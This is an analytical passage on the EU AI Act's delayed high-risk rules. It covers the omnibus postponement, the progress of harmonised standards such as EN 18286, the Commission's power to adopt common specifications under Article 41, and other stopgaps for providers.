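Companies that wanted the pause had also asked for simpler rules, so they can object that the EU postponed the Act's deadlines without fixing its rules. The requirements in Articles 9 to 15 are as general as before.

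The objection is fairer for some companies than for others. Large providers of recruitment or credit-scoring software got little except the later date, but makers of products also got changes to the rules. Legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI used only for convenience or to improve performance, for example, no longer counts as having a safety function. They moved machinery to its own product law, and they told the Commission to identify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit duplicate duties. Small firms may also simplify how they set up their quality management.

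Despite the law's later deadlines, the gap between the standards and the rules will be shorter than in the original timetable, because the standards have been delayed by more than the law. If the first standards arrive in the fourth quarter of 2026 as planned, the Annex III rules will start 11 to 14 months later, compared with 15 months originally. For Annex I systems, the gap falls from 27 months to between 19 and 22.

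The opposite criticism is that the delay leaves people without the Act's protections for longer. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported streamlining the Act but called for stronger safeguards for fundamental rights, according to Mondaq (2026). In a briefing before the trilogues, the European Parliamentary Research Service warned that simplification could upset the fragile balance struck in the original Act's negotiations. If recruitment software rejects someone in 2027, laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, but the software's maker does not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements on data, testing and human oversight.

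The Commission had argued that its proposal would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it changed neither which systems are covered nor the substantive requirements for them. This argument isn't convincing, because the requirements protect nobody until they apply, and the later cut-off in Article 111 lets more systems escape them altogether.

Parliament and the Council gave a better reply in recital 40, arguing that without standards, guidance or national authorities, the original date would have raised costs and jeopardised the effective application of the rules. That is plausible, since a right to a tested and supervised system does little for people in a country that has not appointed a supervisor. They also gave providers a legal basis to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to look for bias before the high-risk rules begin, so that careful companies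 can start now.

This reply justifies a delay better than it justifies the wider exemption. Missing standards are a reason to excuse a company launching a system in 2027 from complying that year, but not to let it sell the same system for years after the standards exist. Legislators could have postponed the rules but kept the old cut-off of August 2026 for Annex III systems, or given private users' systems a final deadline like the one for public authorities.

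They also did little to reduce the risk of another delay. The instruction that the Commission have support ready in due time is in a recital, which explains the law but does not create an enforceable duty. If the standards are late again, the rules will still apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 unless the EU amends the Act a second time.

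## Common specifications and the other ways to fill the gap

By early December 2026, a year before the high-risk rules start to apply to Annex III systems, the Commission had cited one of the standards it requested, EN 18286 on quality management. JTC 21 was still working on the rest. If they come too late, the Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41 of the AI Act, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

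### The first finished standard

*prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* (Smith, 2025) gives the dates of the enquiry on EN 18286 as 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June, as their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports.

The acceleration package of October 2025 would have allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip the formal vote, but they appear to have held one. CEN's catalogue entry, *EN 18286* (2026), lists 11 June 2026 as the closing date of a vote on formal approval. The text also changed after the enquiry, whereas the package would have deferred all comments to a second edition. For example, the approved version mentions high-risk systems in its scope, which the enquiry draft did not.

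Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. Other sources therefore give different dates for the standard's publication, depending on which event they describe. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, while European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, gives October, so it is referring to the citation in the Official Journal. The Commission announced that citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

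EN 18286 deals with how a provider organises itself. The enquiry draft has clauses on management responsibility, staff competence, data management, suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It defines quality as compliance with the law, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, also includes customers' expectations. Its definition of risk follows the Act rather than ISO/IEC 42001 and is based on the probability and severity of harm, including interference with people's fundamental rights.

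A provider can follow all of this and still not know how accurate its system has to be. For each requirement in Articles 9 to 15, the draft has the provider choose one or more of four routes: cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards, or other technical solutions, including the provider's own. Nobody can use the first two yet. For example, the draft gives a maker of recruitment software a procedure for deciding how to test for bias but doesn't specify a test.

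The legal value of the citation is also uncertain, because the omnibus did not extend Article 40(1) from Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15) to Article 17. A provider could argue that the Commission cited the standard anyway, and that recital 21 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) mentions cited standards that give a presumption for the Act's "requirements or obligations". This argument is decent, but a recital cannot extend an article, and a court might read Article 40(1) literally. In practice, an authority would probably hesitate to fault a company for following a standard that the Commission has endorsed.

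### The standards still to come

CEN and CENELEC had planned to deliver the first standards in the fourth quarter of 2026, so EN 18286 was ahead of that schedule. The table lists the subjects in the Commission's request. "pr" marks a draft.

| Subject | Stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
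| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Enquiry draft of May 2026 |
| Transparency and human oversight | Unfinished in October 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Unfinished in October 2026 |
| Datasets and bias | Unfinished in October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Unfinished in October 2026 |

The three enquiry drafts from CEN and CENELEC are *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026). In 2025, JTC 21 approved a scope for the logging draft that also included transparency and human oversight, but the title of the enquiry draft mentions only logging.

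National standards bodies have consulted at different times. Finland collected comments on risk management from 10 May to 9 July, according to the SFS notice *prEN 18228* (2026). Germany's DIN (2026) ran its public enquiry from 11 September to 11 November. If JTC 21 has to address the German comments, it has seven weeks to finish the standard by the end of the year. A formal vote takes two months, so CEN and CENELEC could meet the target only by skipping the vote.

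EN 18286 took about eight and a half months to go from the start of enquiry to publication, and the Commission took another three to cite it. At that pace, the drafts that went to enquiry in May 2026 would be ready for providers in late April 2027, about seven months before the Annex III date.

The later drafts have much less time. A standard that takes as long as EN 18286 must enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027. Skipping the formal vote would move that deadline to about mid-February 2027, or somewhat later. A standard that only just met either deadline would reach companies on the day they had to comply. The standards on datasets and bias are the obvious worry, because they still had no working drafts in November 2025.

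All this assumes that the other standards are no harder than EN 18286, which is generous, given how familiar a subject quality management is.

### What Article 41 allows

The omnibus amended Articles 40, 42 and 43 but left Article 41 alone. Under that article, the Commission may adopt common specifications for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 if it has requested harmonised standards for them and at least one of the following is true:

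- No European standards organisation accepted the request.
- The organisations did not deliver the standards by the deadline.
- The standards do not sufficiently address concerns about fundamental rights.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

A further condition in every case is that the Commission has not cited standards covering the requirements and there is no prospect of a citation "within a reasonable period".

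Before drafting, the Commission has to tell a committee of national representatives that it considers the conditions met. While drafting, it must consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes companies, civil society and academics. CEN and CENELEC are permanent members of the forum, so the Commission would be consulting the organisations whose work it was replacing. National governments then vote on the text and can block it.

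Conforming to common specifications gives a system the same presumption of conformity as conforming to a cited harmonised standard, but only for the requirements they cover. A provider that departs from common specifications must justify that its own solution meets the requirements to at least an equivalent level, whereas one that departs from a harmonised standard does not have to match it.

Common specifications are also temporary. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard, it must repeal the specifications, or the parts that cover the same requirements. If a government thinks a specification falls short of the Act, it can tell the Commission, which may then amend the specification.

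Article 41, like Article 40(1), does not cover Article 17, because Article 17 is outside Section 2. The Commission therefore could not have written common specifications on quality management if EN 18286 had failed. It cannot write them on conformity assessment procedures either, because Article 43 is also outside Section 2.

### Whether the conditions are met

CEN and CENELEC accepted the request but missed its August 2025 deadline, which satisfies the first part of the test. The citation of EN 18286 does not prevent the test from being met, because that standard concerns Article 17. It is unclear whether the Commission can still expect to cite the other standards within a reasonable period, and the Act does not define "reasonable".

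It makes more sense to measure the delay against the date when providers need the standards than from the missed deadline, since the purpose of a standard is to help them comply. By that measure, the omnibus weakened the case for common specifications, because some standards for Articles 8 to 15 may now be ready in time, whereas all of them would have come too late for the old date of 2 August 2026. Counted from the missed deadline, the delay is more than 15 months, which is longer than the gap between delivery and the Annex III date in the original timetable.

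The condition for adopting common specifications is probably met for some requirements and not for others. The Act clearly allows specifications and standards to exist side by side, because the Commission must repeal only the parts of its specifications that overlap with a newly cited standard. For risk management, logging and cybersecurity, it is fair to expect a citation in spring 2027, so the condition is probably not met. For datasets and bias, the Commission would have a good argument that it is.

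Even then, the Commission would be free to do nothing, because Article 41 says that it "may" adopt common specifications. The article also mentions the obligations for general-purpose AI models, but the Commission has no power to adopt common specifications for those unless it has first requested standards. It had not done so by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research.

### Why the Commission has held back

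When CEN and CENELEC announced the first delay in April 2025, the European Commission mentioned temporary alternatives. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it wrote that it was "not planning to develop common specifications" at that stage, but could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if it found that the finished standards did not satisfy the Act's requirements. European Parliament Research's October 2026 account of the missing standards does not mention common specifications.

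This position is narrower than Article 41, which allows the Commission to act when standards are late. The Commission proposes to reconsider only if the standards are finished but poor, so it would not reconsider if JTC 21 never finished them.

Timing is also a problem. The Commission told the Ombudsman that any alternative must be available when the obligations start to apply. If the Commission waits to assess the standards now in enquiry, it may not know until April 2027 whether they are good enough. It would then have about seven months to draft specifications, consult the forum, win the governments' vote and leave companies time to adapt.

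The Commission's experience with medical devices suggests that this is not enough. The EU's 2017 medical devices regulation also covers some products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and dermal fillers, and requires common specifications for them. The Commission had to adopt these by 26 May 2021, a deadline legislators had already extended by a year. It adopted them on 1 December 2022, 18 months late. Those specifications mainly concern physical safety, which is easier to agree on than fairness in hiring.

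More encouragingly, in July 2022 the Commission adopted common specifications in the same field for high-risk laboratory tests, including tests for HIV and hepatitis. They set minimum levels of performance and the minimum number of samples manufacturers must use to demonstrate them. Providers of AI systems lack this kind of detail, and the Commission has shown that it can supply it where the science is settled.

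The Commission says it prefers standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. It also has practical reasons. Most of the people who know the subject well enough to write specifications already sit in JTC 21, and drafting specifications as well would take time away from their work on the standards. Some companies might also have to prepare twice, first for the specifications and then for the standard that replaces them.

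On the other side, questions such as how large a gap between men's and women's rejection rates the law should tolerate are partly political. Unlike a standards committee of volunteers, the Commission and national governments answer to voters, at least indirectly. Anyone could read common specifications free of charge, and EU rules on access to documents would apply to the Commission's drafting papers. With standards, the European Ombudsman can only ask the Commission to press private organisations for more openness, as she did in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

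Common specifications would also let providers of biometric systems check their own compliance under Article 43(1), which guidance, however good, cannot do.

The Commission could start now on specifications for datasets and bias, where the standards are most likely to be late, and leave the rest to JTC 21. Some of this work would be wasted if the standards arrived on time, but if they are late and the Commission hasn't started, providers will face the Act's most contested requirements with neither standards nor specifications.

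### Guidelines and other stopgaps

The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems are also late. Article 6 required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026) reported that the Commission missed that date because it needed more time to take in stakeholders' comments. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note, reported that the Commission had released a draft by mid-June.

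These guidelines help a company work out whether its system is high-risk, but they cannot replace standards. A company that learns from them that its recruitment software is high-risk still has to find out what "sufficiently representative" data are. The guidance that the Commission mentioned to the Ombudsman could deal with such points, but it would not give a presumption of conformity, and courts and national authorities could disagree with it.

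For general-purpose models, the Commission has already filled a similar gap with a code of practice. It presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, though European Parliament Research notes that only standards provide a presumption of conformity. The Commission has offered nothing similar for high-risk systems.

The omnibus contains several provisions on standards and assessment, but most of them do little about the delay:

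- **Joint standards.** A new passage in Article 40(2) tells the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product law together. Under recital 21, these should build on AI standards that the Commission has already cited. The missing standards therefore have to come first.
- **Machinery.** Legislators added an interim presumption of conformity to Article 20 of the Machinery Regulation. It is of no use to providers of Annex III systems.
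- **Cybersecurity.** A new paragraph in Article 42 covers high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products. If they meet that law's conditions, authorities must treat them as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The rule already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act, and legislators repeated it to make it easier to find.
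- **Outside assessors.** Notified bodies that already work under the product laws may assess high-risk AI systems for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, six months before the rules start for Annex I systems, so the bodies will need a designation under the AI Act to continue.

The cybersecurity rule is the most useful of these because it gives some providers a route to legal certainty that does not depend on JTC 21. But it covers only part of one article, and the main obligations of the Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the Annex III date.

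### Proposals that would change the fallback

In May 2025 the Commission proposed a regulation (procedure 2025/0134) that would let it adopt common specifications under more of the EU's product laws, including those on protective equipment and gas appliances. The proposal would not amend Article 41 of the AI Act, but it could still help some makers of Annex I systems, who need technical rules for the product as well as for the AI inside it. If the product standards were missing, the Commission could adopt common specifications in their place.

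The standardisation regulation that the Commission proposed in autumn 2026 matters more for Article 41. The article relies on the 2012 regulation at almost every step, including the request to the standards organisations, the deadline, the committee that the Commission must inform, and the citation. Replacing the 2012 regulation could change how quickly standards arrive and how the Commission establishes that they are late, even if the wording of Article 41 stays the same.

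Neither proposal is likely to save the current timetable. Parliament and the Council took eight months to adopt the digital omnibus, even with a deadline forcing them to hurry. If they took as long over a new standardisation regulation, it would become law in mid-2027, too late to govern most of the work on the standards that providers need by December 2027.
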